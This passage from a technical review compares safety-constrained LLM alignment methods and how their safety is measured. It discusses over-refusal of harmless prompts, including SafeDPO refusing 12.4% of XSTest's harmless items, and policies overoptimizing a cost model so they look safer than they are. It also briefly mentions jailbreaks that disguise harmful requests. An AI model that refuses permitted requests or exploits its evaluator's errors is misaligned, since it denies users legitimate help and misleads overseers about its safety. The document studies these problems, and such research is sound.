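SafeDPO was far safer than its starting model according to every evaluation. Its lead over Safe RLHF was 7.9 percentage points by the cost model's scores but only 1.1 points, or 11 labels in 1,000, by the annotators' labels. The annotators were not uniformly stricter than the cost model, since they labeled fewer Safe RLHF responses unsafe.

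The third baseline in the table tests whether cleaning the data is enough by dropping every pair whose preferred response is unsafe and then running ordinary DPO. Half of the trained model's responses were still unsafe. SafeDPO keeps some of these pairs by swapping the preferred and rejected responses. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues added SafeDPO's margin between safe and unsafe responses to DPO for harmlessness. The violation rate fell from 23.18% to 6.12%, fairly close to SafeDPO's rate.

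The paper also counts how often two models failed on the same prompt according to the cost model. Safe RLHF gave an unsafe response on 16 of the 25 prompts where SafeDPO did (64%), but on only 72 of the other 773 (9%). The starting model failed on 24 of the 25. So the remaining failures are concentrated on certain prompts. Those prompts may be unusually hard to answer safely, or the cost model may tend to give high costs to any response to them. Having people read many more sampled responses to these 25 prompts would help separate these explanations.

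### Refusals of harmless requests

All three evaluators can count a refusal as safe. A model that refused every request would therefore have a violation rate near zero and pass the test, even though it would be useless. Reports of a violation rate should also include the model's refusal rate on harmless requests.

Kim and colleagues measured both with XSTest, a public benchmark of 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. The harmless prompts resemble dangerous ones, such as one that asks how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty. GPT-5.1 judged the responses, and the over-refusal rate includes partial refusals.

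| Model | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 85.5% | 0% |
| DPO for helpfulness, safe preferred responses only | 73.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 18.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 15.5% | 3.2% |
| P-SACPO | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| SACPO | 14.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 0% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was 100% harmless and refused 31 of the 250 harmless prompts (12.4%). SACPO was 86% harmless and refused six. SafeDPO has the lower violation rate, but the choice between them depends on how much harm an unsafe answer would do and how often users ask harmless questions that sound dangerous. The 12.4% probably overstates how often SafeDPO would refuse everyday requests, since XSTest uses prompts chosen to invite mistakes.

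Each of the other constrained models had a much higher violation rate here than when GPT-4 judged it on PKU-SafeRLHF. SACPO's rate rose from 3.88% to 14%. Both the prompts and the judge changed, so it is unclear which caused the increases.

A helpfulness score on harmful prompts is a poor substitute for a refusal rate. The human annotators rated 49.9% of SafeDPO's responses as helpful, compared with 86.8% of the starting model's. But they were told to count a direct answer to a harmful question as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so a safer model would inevitably score lower. Wachi and colleagues measured helpfulness separately from safety, using 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. In early experiments, they had noticed that GPT-4's helpfulness ratings for some safety-trained models were higher than their own.

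A model can also be safe but useless without refusing. Huang and colleagues published a sample response in which a model trained by DPO for safety alone answered a request for a phishing email with garbled advice against it. This response would probably count as a success in a violation rate.

### MoCAN's constraint check and a conflicting retest

Huang and colleagues directly tested whether MoCAN met its constraint, which requires a certain gain in average safety score over the starting model. They trained one model for each of eight required gains. They used the v1.0 cost model, which had also guided the training, to score two responses to each test prompt, and computed 95% confidence intervals by resampling.

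| Required gain | 95% interval for the measured gain |
|---|---|
| −1.4 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 1.2 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 2.8 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 3.5 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 4.2 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 4.5 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 5.4 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

If the whole interval must reach the requirement, only the models for 1.2 and 3.5 pass. For the strictest requirement, the whole interval falls short, though its upper end misses by very little. The middle of the interval is never more than about 0.2 below the requirement, so "nearly satisfied" is fair for average gains. The check does not show how many responses were unsafe.

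Huang and colleagues left PeCAN out of this check because it has no safety model of its own. Kim and colleagues trained both MoCAN and PeCAN with the published code and scored the responses with a separate cost model. Their results are hard to reconcile with the original ones. At every $\lambda$ they tried, between 50% and 60% of MoCAN's responses were unsafe and its mean cost was above zero. PeCAN did much better at high $\lambda$, with 12.12% of responses unsafe at $\lambda = 1$ and 9.37% at $\lambda = 3.2$. Huang and colleagues had found PeCAN slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4 Turbo compared responses.

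The change from the v1.0 to the unified cost model may explain some of the conflict. The retrained MoCAN models may also have differed from the originals. Scoring one set of MoCAN responses with both cost models would show how much of the gap comes from the change in cost model.

### Mean costs on newer base models

Wei and colleagues retrained several methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and scored them with the v1.0 cost model. The table shows mean costs with 95% intervals, with the sign of the published scores reversed so that lower is safer.

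| Model | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.92 ± 0.61 | −3.19 ± 0.89 |
| PeCAN, $\lambda = 3.2$ | −0.49 ± 0.64 | −3.49 ± 0.86 |
| P-SACPO | +1.01 ± 0.84 | −5.73 ± 0.92 |
| SACPO | +0.22 ± 0.87 | −6.83 ± 0.89 |
| SafeDPO | −12.97 ± 0.38 | −8.06 ± 0.75 |
| PD-DPO, $\lambda = 3$ | −13.63 ± 0.45 | −8.33 ± 0.82 |
| PD-IPO, $\lambda = 0.75$ | −16.07 ± 0.18 | −17.11 ± 0.14 |

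PD-IPO, a variant of PD-DPO with a squared loss, limits how often a response would lose a comparison on harmlessness. A rival group trained SafeDPO on two other base models and found low costs on both, which supports the method. But both starting models already met a mean limit of zero before any constrained training, so meeting that limit is weak evidence that the training worked.

On Llama 3, P-SACPO's whole interval is above zero, so it fails a mean limit of zero and is less safe than the model it started from. This result may reflect the training settings more than the method. Wei and colleagues trained every method for one pass through the data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, because they found these base models sensitive to fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues had trained PeCAN for three passes at a rate 500 times higher. The new PeCAN models may have barely changed during training, which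 would explain why their costs are so close to the starting models'. SafeDPO's usual learning rate is also $10^{-6}$, so the shared setting suited it better.

A mean does limit the violation rate if it is far below zero and the costs vary little. If the costs have mean $-m$ and standard deviation $s$, Cantelli's inequality guarantees that

$$\mathbb{P}(c > 0) \le \frac{s^2}{s^2 + m^2}.$$

The width of a confidence interval gives a rough value for $s$. With about 800 responses, PD-IPO's interval on Llama 3 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6, so at most 2.5% of its responses could have a cost above zero. The same calculation gives an upper bound of 18% for PD-DPO. With 3,000 responses, the bound for PD-IPO would rise to about 9%, because the same interval would imply more variation. The actual rates could be much lower than these bounds, and counting the existing scores above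 zero would give them directly.

Wei and colleagues also built a version of PD-DPO that adjusts $\lambda$ to meet a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 1.16 to 1.40 increased the mean cost from −12.23 to −0.84. During training, the method estimates cost from stored safety labels, reweighted by how much more or less likely the current policy is to give each response. The threshold applies to that estimate, so changing it can make the policy more or less safe, but a threshold of 1.16 does not mean that the mean cost under the v1.0 cost model will be at most 1.16.

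The comparison leaves out CAID, a 2025 method that extends MoCAN's approach to several rounds of training, because CAID's developers had not released code or a model.

### How narrow the tests are

All four papers trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and drew most of their safety tests from the same dataset, so their reported violation rates are mostly for new questions similar to those used in training.

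The models are also small, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO at five sizes and, using the unified cost model, measured violation rates of 3.62% (1.5 billion), 4.50% (3 billion), 2.76% (7 billion), 2.12% (8 billion) and 3.00% (13 billion). In the main results, the same 7-billion model has a rate of 3.13%, which is three more violations out of 798 responses. The rates show no clear trend with size, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of size because the models come from different families. Kim and colleagues list using only one dataset and testing no models above 13 billion parameters as limitations.

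Some tests, including XSTest, use other prompts. In Tran and colleagues' SALAD-Bench test, SACPO did far worse on adult content than on other subjects. Wei and colleagues measured mean costs on AlpacaEval and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Neither set concentrates on harmful requests, so a low cost on either is weak evidence of how a policy handles them.

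Adversarial prompts such as jailbreaks are a harder test because they disguise a harmful request, for example as fiction or a coding task, to get around a model's refusals. A model with a low violation rate on plainly worded requests may still have a high one under such attacks. Wachi and colleagues used 83 red-team prompts, which are closer to an attack than ordinary test questions are, but they reported a win rate for them rather than a violation rate.

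## What happens when one cost model both trains and evaluates the policy?

Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO with the same cost model that guided its training, and Huang and colleagues did the same for MoCAN. Every cost model makes mistakes, and training a policy towards low scores also encourages harmful responses that the model scores too low. Scoring the trained policy with the same model repeats those mistakes, so the policy looks safer than it is.

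### Choosing low scores also chooses errors

From here on, let $c$ be the true cost of a response, meaning the score that careful human judgement would support, and let $\hat c$ be the cost model's score. The difference between them is the error $e$:

$$\hat c(x,y) = c(x,y) + e(x,y).$$

We assume the cost model's errors average zero over the reference policy's responses, so it measures that policy's average cost correctly. In the example below, the reference policy gives four kinds of response equally often. As a simple stand-in for training, we draw two responses at random and keep the one with the lower learned cost.

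| Kind of response | True cost | Error | Learned cost | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, scored too low | −2 | −5 | −7 | 25% | 43.75% |
| Unsafe, scored too low | +6 | −5 | +1 | 25% | 31.25% |
| Safe, scored too high | −2 | +5 | +3 | 25% | 18.75% |
| Unsafe, scored too high | +6 | +5 | +11 | 25% | 6.25% |

Before selection, the true and learned mean costs are both +2. Afterwards, the learned mean is −1.5, which is within the limit of zero, but the true mean is +1.0, which exceeds it. Error accounts for 2.5 points of the 3.5-point improvement in the learned score. Unsafe responses that the cost model scores too low have also become more common. An evaluator whose errors were unrelated to the cost model's would report a mean of about +1.0.

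Constrained training does something similar. Its exact solution multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor proportional to $\exp((r - \lambda \hat c)/\beta)$. Leave the reward $r$ aside, and suppose that true costs and errors are independent and normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The mean true cost then falls by $\lambda\sigma_c^2/\beta$ and the mean error falls by $\lambda\sigma_e^2/\beta$, so the share of the measured improvement that is real is

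$$\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

80% of the improvement is real if the standard deviation of the errors is half that of the true costs, and 50% is real if the two are equal. The inflation grows in proportion to $\lambda$, so putting more weight on safety during training makes the score less trustworthy.

The true cost still falls in this simple case, but it can rise if the errors are most negative on the most harmful responses. For example, a cost model that gives low scores to calm, well-organised text might underestimate the cost of the most usable instructions for a crime. If true cost and error have covariance $\kappa$, the mean true cost changes by $-\lambda(\sigma_c^2 + \kappa)/\beta$, so it rises when $\kappa$ is below $-\sigma_c^2$.

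Huang and colleagues prove a worst-case version for MoCAN. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical (root-mean-square) error in the safety model's score difference between two of the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Let $\rho$ be the factor by which training has raised or lowered a response's probability. Their bound on how far the true safety gain can fall short of the required margin is equivalent to

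$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt 2}\left(1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\rho^2]}\right).$$

If training leaves the policy unchanged, the bound is about $1.4\varepsilon$. It rises to $2.9\varepsilon$ if training concentrates the policy on responses that hold a tenth of the reference policy's probability, and to $23\varepsilon$ if they hold a thousandth. Accuracy on the reference policy's responses is therefore a weak guarantee for a policy that has changed a lot.

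### Research on overoptimization

Machine learning researchers call this problem overoptimization. The term often covers any improvement in a learned score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which raising the learned score lowers the true score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023 in an artificial setting. A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human annotators, so they could compute the true reward of any policy. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gold reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and then declined. The normal example above also gives a square-root rise but never a decline, so the decline in their results suggests that real errors are not simply independent noise.

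In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in direct alignment algorithms, the family of offline methods that includes DPO. These methods train without a separate reward model, so overoptimization can occur even when training uses no learned score. SafeDPO, for instance, could still learn mistakes in its safety labels. But its training does not favor responses that a particular cost model misjudges, so a later test with a cost model is more informative.

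More recent papers cover remedies and limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) addresses the offline case with importance sampling, which reweights stored data to resemble data from another distribution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies how the information in preference data limits the reward a policy can reach. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how much is lost by training on an imperfect reward instead of the true one.

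This research is mostly about rewards. For a cost, the curve is inverted, so the true cost falls and later rises while the learned cost keeps falling. A method that sets $\lambda$ from the learned cost would not detect the rise. It might even lower $\lambda$, because the policy would appear to be well within the constraint.

### How the cost model enters offline training

C-DPO and MoCAN both use a cost model to decide which stored response the policy should learn to prefer. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a prompt has two stored responses.

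| Response | Reward | True cost | Learned cost | $r - \lambda c$ | $r - \lambda \hat c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | −2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

Under the true costs, B should clearly be the preferred response. But the cost model underestimates A's cost by five points, so C-DPO labels A as preferred. MoCAN samples the label from the Bradley-Terry model, so it labels A as preferred with a probability of 73%, compared with 2% under the true costs. With either method, training raises the probability of harmful responses like A, and the same cost model is likely to underestimate the cost of similar responses in the test.

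Relabelling can only choose between two stored responses, so it probably exploits the cost model's errors less than online training, which scores new responses at every step. However, C-DPO also uses its cost model to adjust $\lambda$ between rounds and to choose the final policy, which favours policies whose costs the model underestimates. C-DPO ran for 15 rounds, with $\lambda$ starting at 0.5 and settling near 0.4.

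Liu and colleagues used other prompts for the final test. This removes the effect of chance in the earlier sample, but the cost model still underestimates the policy's costs on the new prompts. The C-DPO policy with $\lambda = 0.4$ passed with a mean cost of −0.58, so if the model underestimated its costs by an average of only 0.6, its true mean would be above the limit.

### Reasons to test with the training model

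Liu and colleagues say they used the same public reward and cost models for training and evaluation to keep the two consistent and the results comparable. Earlier studies had also used these models. Even the DPO baseline learned from pairs that the reward model had relabelled. Huang and colleagues similarly describe their models as surrogates for the ground truth. Both groups treat the learned scores as the truth and test how well an algorithm optimises them.

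Using the same cost model for training and evaluation is a reasonable way to test an optimiser. Before training, MoCAN forecasts how much one particular model's scores will change, so checking the forecast with another model would mix forecasting errors with disagreements between the models. Using one model also makes a failure easy to interpret, because when MoCAN's measured gain fell slightly short of its strictest requirement, disagreement between evaluators could not be the reason.

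Using one cost model also makes some comparisons fairer. Safe RLHF trained Beaver-v1 against a cost model too, so a test with a similar model may understate the costs of both Beaver-v1 and C-DPO. The starting model and plain DPO for helpfulness do not have this advantage. But a limit on harm applies to a policy's actual cost, and the shared bias does not cancel when a policy's score is compared with a fixed limit. It is best to report the training model's score as a check on the training and use a separate evaluator to decide whether the policy passes.

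### Safe RLHF and SafeDPO under two cost models

The clearest evidence of inflated scores is in an appendix to the SafeDPO paper, where Kim and colleagues score six policies under two cost models. They describe the first, v1.0, as closely resembling the cost model that trained their Safe RLHF policy. They use the second, the unified cost model, for their main results. The table reports harmlessness, which is mean cost with its sign flipped, so higher is safer.

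| Policy | Harmlessness, v1.0 | Harmlessness, unified | Harmless ratio, v1.0 | Harmless ratio, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.00 | −0.77 | 45.25% | 45.49% |
| DPO for helpfulness | −3.53 | −2.23 | 36.00% | 37.59% |
| DPO for helpfulness, safe preferred responses only | −0.53 | −0.20 | 48.88% | 49.75% |
| DPO for harmlessness | 3.96 | 3.14 | 73.00% | 75.69% |
| SafeDPO | 7.65 | 5.97 | 96.00% | 96.87% |
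| Safe RLHF | 11.82 | 3.63 | 91.25% | 88.97% |

Safe RLHF is far ahead on harmlessness under v1.0 but well behind SafeDPO under the unified model. SafeDPO was trained on labels without a cost model, and its score drops much less between the two. The starting model's score hardly changes.

The two cost models may use different scales, so a lower score under the second does not by itself show that the first was wrong. For each of the five policies other than Safe RLHF, the unified score is within 0.25 points of $0.2 + 0.74 \times$ the v1.0 score, which gives a rough conversion between the scales. This conversion accounts for almost all of SafeDPO's drop, but it would put Safe RLHF at about 9.0, 5.4 points above its actual unified score.

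That estimate extends the line beyond its highest data point, 7.65, and the unified scale might flatten for very safe answers. But flattening is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If safe answers had the same average cost for SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, and unsafe answers did too, the unsafe answers would need an average cost of about 23 to produce the two published means. The same calculation for the starting model gives about 7.

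Other scores also suggest overoptimization. Safe RLHF ranked first of the six for helpfulness under the v1.0 reward model, but fourth under the unified reward model. GPT-4, which was not used in training, gave SafeDPO a higher average safety score than Safe RLHF (9.92 against 9.57 out of 10). Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF overoptimized the v1.0 type of evaluator. The evidence supports this, although the exact size of the effect depends on how the scales are converted.

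The harmless ratio changed much less. Safe RLHF's two ratios match 70 unsafe responses out of 800 and 88 out of 798. It is the only policy whose ratio fell, but if the two evaluations used separately sampled responses, a difference of 18 could easily be chance. Training seems to have inflated how far below zero the responses scored but had little effect on how many scored below zero. This inflation matters most for a limit on the mean. Safe RLHF meets a mean limit of zero under either model. A stricter limit of −5 on the v1.0 scale converts to about −3.9 on the unified scale, and Safe RLHF would easily meet it on the v1.0 scale but narrowly miss it on the unified scale.

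Safe RLHF trains online, so the result does not directly apply to C-DPO or MoCAN. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues scored their policies with a second cost model.

### MoCAN under a second cost model

When Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN, the unified model rated at least half of MoCAN's responses unsafe. MoCAN may still have met its constraint, which requires a margin over the reference policy, Alpaca-7B, rather than a cost below zero. That margin is unknown because Kim and colleagues, whose own starting model had further fine-tuning, give no unified score for Alpaca-7B.

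The change in gain from one value of $\lambda$ to another is still informative, because the reference policy's score cancels out. The table shows the original gains next to the retrained models' scores.

| $\lambda$ | Gain over reference policy, v1.0 (Huang and colleagues) | Harmlessness, unified (Kim and colleagues) | Harmless ratio, unified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.48 to −0.90 | −1.64 | 40.50% |
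| 0.5 | 1.24 to 1.91 | −1.59 | 40.13% |
| 0.9 | 3.61 to 4.14 | −0.91 | 45.13% |
| 2.0 | 5.00 to 5.39 | −0.24 | 49.75% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 2.0 improved the v1.0 score by about 6.4 points. With the conversion above, the unified score should have improved by about 4.7 points, but it improved by only 1.4. Such a gap could arise if training selected for the v1.0 model's errors.

However, a second evaluation by Huang and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that explanation. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare responses, and MoCAN was rated the safest of the methods tested at any given level of helpfulness. GPT-4 Turbo had no role in MoCAN's training, so it should not have favoured responses that merely exploited the v1.0 model's errors. Differences between the retrained models and the originals are at least as plausible a cause.

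### How independent is a second cost model?

A second cost model removes only the errors that it does not share with the first. Split each model's error into a shared part $s$ and a part of its own, $u$:

$$\hat c_1 = c + s + u_1, \qquad \hat c_2 = c + s + u_2.$$

Training against $\hat c_1$ selects for low values of both the shared error $s$ and the first model's separate error $u_1$. Testing with $\hat c_2$ reveals the part of the apparent improvement that comes from $u_1$, but $s$ still makes the policy look safer than it is. Suppose that true cost, shared error and separate error are independent and normally distributed, and that they account for 64%, 16% and 20% of the variance in each model's scores. If training improves the first model's score by 10 points, the second model's score will improve by 8 points and the true cost by 6.4. A tester who compared the two scores might conclude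 that the first was inflated by 2 points, when it was inflated by 3.6.

Two cost models trained on the same labels share the annotators' mistakes. If the annotators often missed a subtle privacy violation, both models will tend to score it as safe. They may also share weaknesses from a common base model. The unified model was trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and started from LLaMA and Alpaca, according to the model card for PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*. The policies in the SafeDPO comparison were trained on data from the same project, and most of them started from the same family of models. Ji, Hong and colleagues report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that Llama-family models also generated the dataset's answers. Kim and colleagues call the unified model an independent evaluator, but "partly independent" would be more accurate.

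The Safe RLHF result suggests that errors carry over between similar models. Kim and colleagues describe v1.0 as closely related to the cost model that trained their policy, and v1.0 gave the policy a very high score. Training a second network on nearly the same data with nearly the same settings is therefore not enough.

Shared labels could also favour SafeDPO, which learned directly from safety labels in this dataset. If the unified model makes some of the same mistakes as the labels, that could help explain why SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF was much smaller with human annotators, although the human test may just have been less precise.

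### Ways to get a more independent verdict

A simple first step is to split the labelled data by prompt, train one cost model on each half, and use the second model only to evaluate the policy. Mistakes that come from the random choice of examples will then differ between the two models. However, both models still learn the same annotators' habits, and each has less training data.

Labels from a different project address those habits. The new annotators should work from separate instructions and ideally label answers from other language models. Switching from PKU-SafeRLHF to BeaverTails would help less than it might seem, since Ji and colleagues describe them as sibling projects. However, a separate project may define harm differently. One set of instructions might count any sexual content as unsafe and another only illegal content. The zero point of the cost would then move, and some disagreements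 would not be errors.

Using a different architecture or base model for the evaluation cost model helps with errors that come from the network rather than the labels. A model pretrained on different text may not fail on the same inputs as the first, but it will still learn the labels' mistakes if it is trained on the same labels. Changing both the labels and the base model is better than changing either alone, though it makes it harder to find out why the two cost models disagree.

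Ensembles average the scores of several cost models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains theoretically why they reduce the harm from an imperfect reward. In the example with shared and separate errors, 64% of the measured improvement was real when the policy was trained against one model. Averaging five models cuts the variance of the separate errors to a fifth and raises the real share to 76%. No number of models could raise it above 80%, because averaging does not reduce the shared error. An ensemble used in training also can't serve as a separate evaluator, so at least one model should be kept out of the ensemble for evaluation.

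A separate evaluator can lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose a developer compares five equally safe policies, and the evaluator's errors in estimating their mean costs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. On average, the policy with the lowest estimated cost will look about 0.6 points safer than it is. To avoid this, the developer can use one evaluator to choose the policy and another for the final test.

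Human labels on the finished policy's own responses are the most direct check, because people can catch mistakes that every available cost model shares. They are also expensive, and the labelers may share the original annotators' misunderstandings. A tester can reduce the expense by scoring many responses with a cost model and having people relabel a random sample. Suppose the model rates 3% of 2,000 responses unsafe, and people find eight more unsafe responses than the model did in a random sample of 400. The correction adds 8/400, or 2 percentage points, which brings the violation rate to 5%. The sample must include responses that the model rated safe, because training tends to leave violations that the model misses.

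## Can the verdict be trusted on text unlike the training data?

An evaluator that played no part in training can still misjudge the finished policy, because it learned from labels on other models' responses. Users may also send prompts unlike those in the test. The two problems are separate, and together they make up the gap between the measured cost and the cost in use:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D,\pi}[\hat c] - \mathbb{E}_{D',\pi}[c] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,\pi}[\hat c - c]}_{\text{error on new responses}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,\pi}[c] - \mathbb{E}_{D',\pi}[c]}_{\text{change of prompts}}.$$

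Here $D$ stands for the test prompts and $D'$ for the prompts that users send after release. As before, $c$ is the true cost of a response and $\hat c$ is the evaluator's score.

Sampling fresh responses ensures that the scored text comes from the right policy, but it removes neither term. Sampling ten times as many would make the estimate of the average score more precise without narrowing the gap.

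### A bound on the evaluator's error

Suppose people have checked a cost model on the reference policy's responses and found it accurate. How wrong can it be about the trained policy? Let $w(x,y) = \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. An average over the trained policy's responses equals an average over the reference policy's responses weighted by $w$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

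$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat c - c]\big| = \big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w\,(\hat c - c)]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[(\hat c - c)^2]}.$$

The last factor is the cost model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. The factor before it equals 1 if training changed nothing and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. With an error of 1 point and $\mathbb{E}[w^2] = 25$, the measured mean cost can be wrong by up to 5 points, so if the measured mean is −4, the true mean could be as high as +1.

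An error this large is possible. Suppose the trained policy gives only responses that made up 4% of the reference policy's output. Then $w$ is 25 for those responses and 0 for the rest, and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is $0.04 \times 625 = 25$. If the cost model underestimates the cost of those responses by 5 points and scores the other 96% perfectly, its root-mean-square error on the reference policy is 1. The error would usually be smaller if it were unrelated to how training changed the policy, but training against a cost model favours responses that the model scores too low.

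By the same argument, the error in a violation rate is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,m}$, where $m$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that the evaluator misclassifies. At the best accuracy Dai and colleagues reported, a cost model misclassified 4.38% of responses. If that rate held for the reference policy and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ were 25, the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative. With the same $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, the bound would guarantee an error of at most two percentage points only if the evaluator misclassified no more than one response in 62,500.

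A tester can roughly estimate $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$, because both language models give the probability of any text. These probabilities also give the KL divergence, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w^2]$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$. A divergence of 3.2 therefore makes $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ at least about 25. A divergence of 10 makes it at least 22,000, and the bound is then at least about 150 times the original error.

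### Coverage in the published guarantees

The proofs for offline constrained methods contain similar factors, though they can be easy to miss. In their main text, Huang and colleagues state MoCAN's worst-case shortfall in safety (Theorem 3) as $O(\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the safety model's error on the reference policy's responses. This notation omits the multiplier from the earlier bound, $1 + \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}$, which appears only in their appendix. The multiplier applies to $\sigma = \varepsilon/\sqrt 2$, the error for a single response after removing any shift common to all responses to the same prompt. If $\sigma$ is 1 and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ is 25, the shortfall can reach 6 points. The strictest safety gain they required in their tests was 5.4 points, so the guarantee would allow a policy slightly less safe than its starting model. Bounding the difference between the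 averages directly gives $\sigma\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]-1}$, which is a little tighter (4.9 points here) and correctly falls to zero when training changes nothing.

The multiplier is finite if all scores are bounded, as Huang and colleagues note, but it can still be very large. At their setting of $\beta = 0.1$, if the combined scores for a prompt span one point, $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ for the ideal policy can reach about 5,500 and the multiplier about 75. Their constraint test also treats the v1.0 cost model as the truth, so it gives no value of $\varepsilon$ for the bound.

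SACPO's guarantee measures coverage in terms of the dataset. Wachi and colleagues assume that true reward and safety are linear functions of a list of features of each response. Their coverage term, written here as $\nu(x,y)$, is large when a response's features point in directions that the data rarely explore. In the simplest case, each kind of response has its own feature, and $\nu = 1/\sqrt{\kappa + n}$ for a kind with $n$ labelled examples and a small constant $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, 99 examples give a value of 0.1 and no examples give a value of 1. If the policy passes according to the learned safety function, the true violation of the limit is at most

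$$a\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi^*}\left[\nu(x,y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\Gamma(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $a$ is a statistical constant and $\Gamma$ combines the uncertainty in reward, in safety and in the multiplier $\lambda$. The exponential makes the bound very sensitive to gaps in the data. At $\beta = 0.1$, an uncertainty of 0.1 multiplies the coverage term by about 7, and an uncertainty of 0.5 multiplies it by 22,000. The average is also over responses from $\pi^*$, the true optimal policy, which a tester doesn't have.

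Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, prove a bound with coverage terms for both the optimal policy and the policies produced in training. They acknowledge that the violation can be large if the data lack coverage. Their method has the same name, PD-DPO, and the same two-stage design as Wei and colleagues' method. Du and colleagues also criticise the two earlier guarantees, SACPO's because the method has no step that keeps its multiplier close to the best one, and MoCAN's because its proof assumes that the optimal policy still meets the constraint under the learned safety model, which is hard to verify.

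Their own bound treats every prompt-response pair as a separate feature, so a label on one answer carries no information about a near-identical one. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of possible pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{450}$ texts of 100 tokens, so the bound shows what the error depends on but doesn't give a usable number. A second version of the method collects new comparisons during training, with a bonus for exploring responses that the data cover poorly. Its guarantee no longer depends on the original data's coverage, but the experiments use only the offline version.

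### Probability on responses absent from the data

These bounds matter more because DPO can move the policy away from the stored responses. Its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, so both can lose probability while the gap widens. Several groups had already observed this when Razin, Malladi and colleagues, in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), named it likelihood displacement and studied where the lost probability goes.

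Their simplest experiment used DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token long. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten choices of prompt, with probabilities from before training and from the point of the largest drop.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
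|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The shift in the first row is harmless, since the probability moved to answers with the same meaning. In the other rows, some of it moved to answers with the opposite meaning. This tended to happen when the preferred and rejected answers were similar.

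A toy version of the theory explains why. A language model stores a vector for each token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector and the model's internal state. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the state by $-1 - (-2) = +1$, towards agreement. The score of "No" falls by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, so the loss decreases, but the score of "Yes" rises by 1.

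Razin and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct by DPO to refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced the problem to pairs whose two responses had similar internal representations, and removing those pairs before training prevented it. Adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response helped less.

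Displacement does not always do this much damage. In tests by Kim and colleagues, DPO on harmlessness rankings cut the starting model's violation rate by more than half. But a policy can become less safe even while its loss steadily improves or it ranks a high proportion of stored pairs correctly. Sampling new answers from the policy would reveal a collapse in refusals like the one in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, provided the evaluator recognises those answers as harmful.

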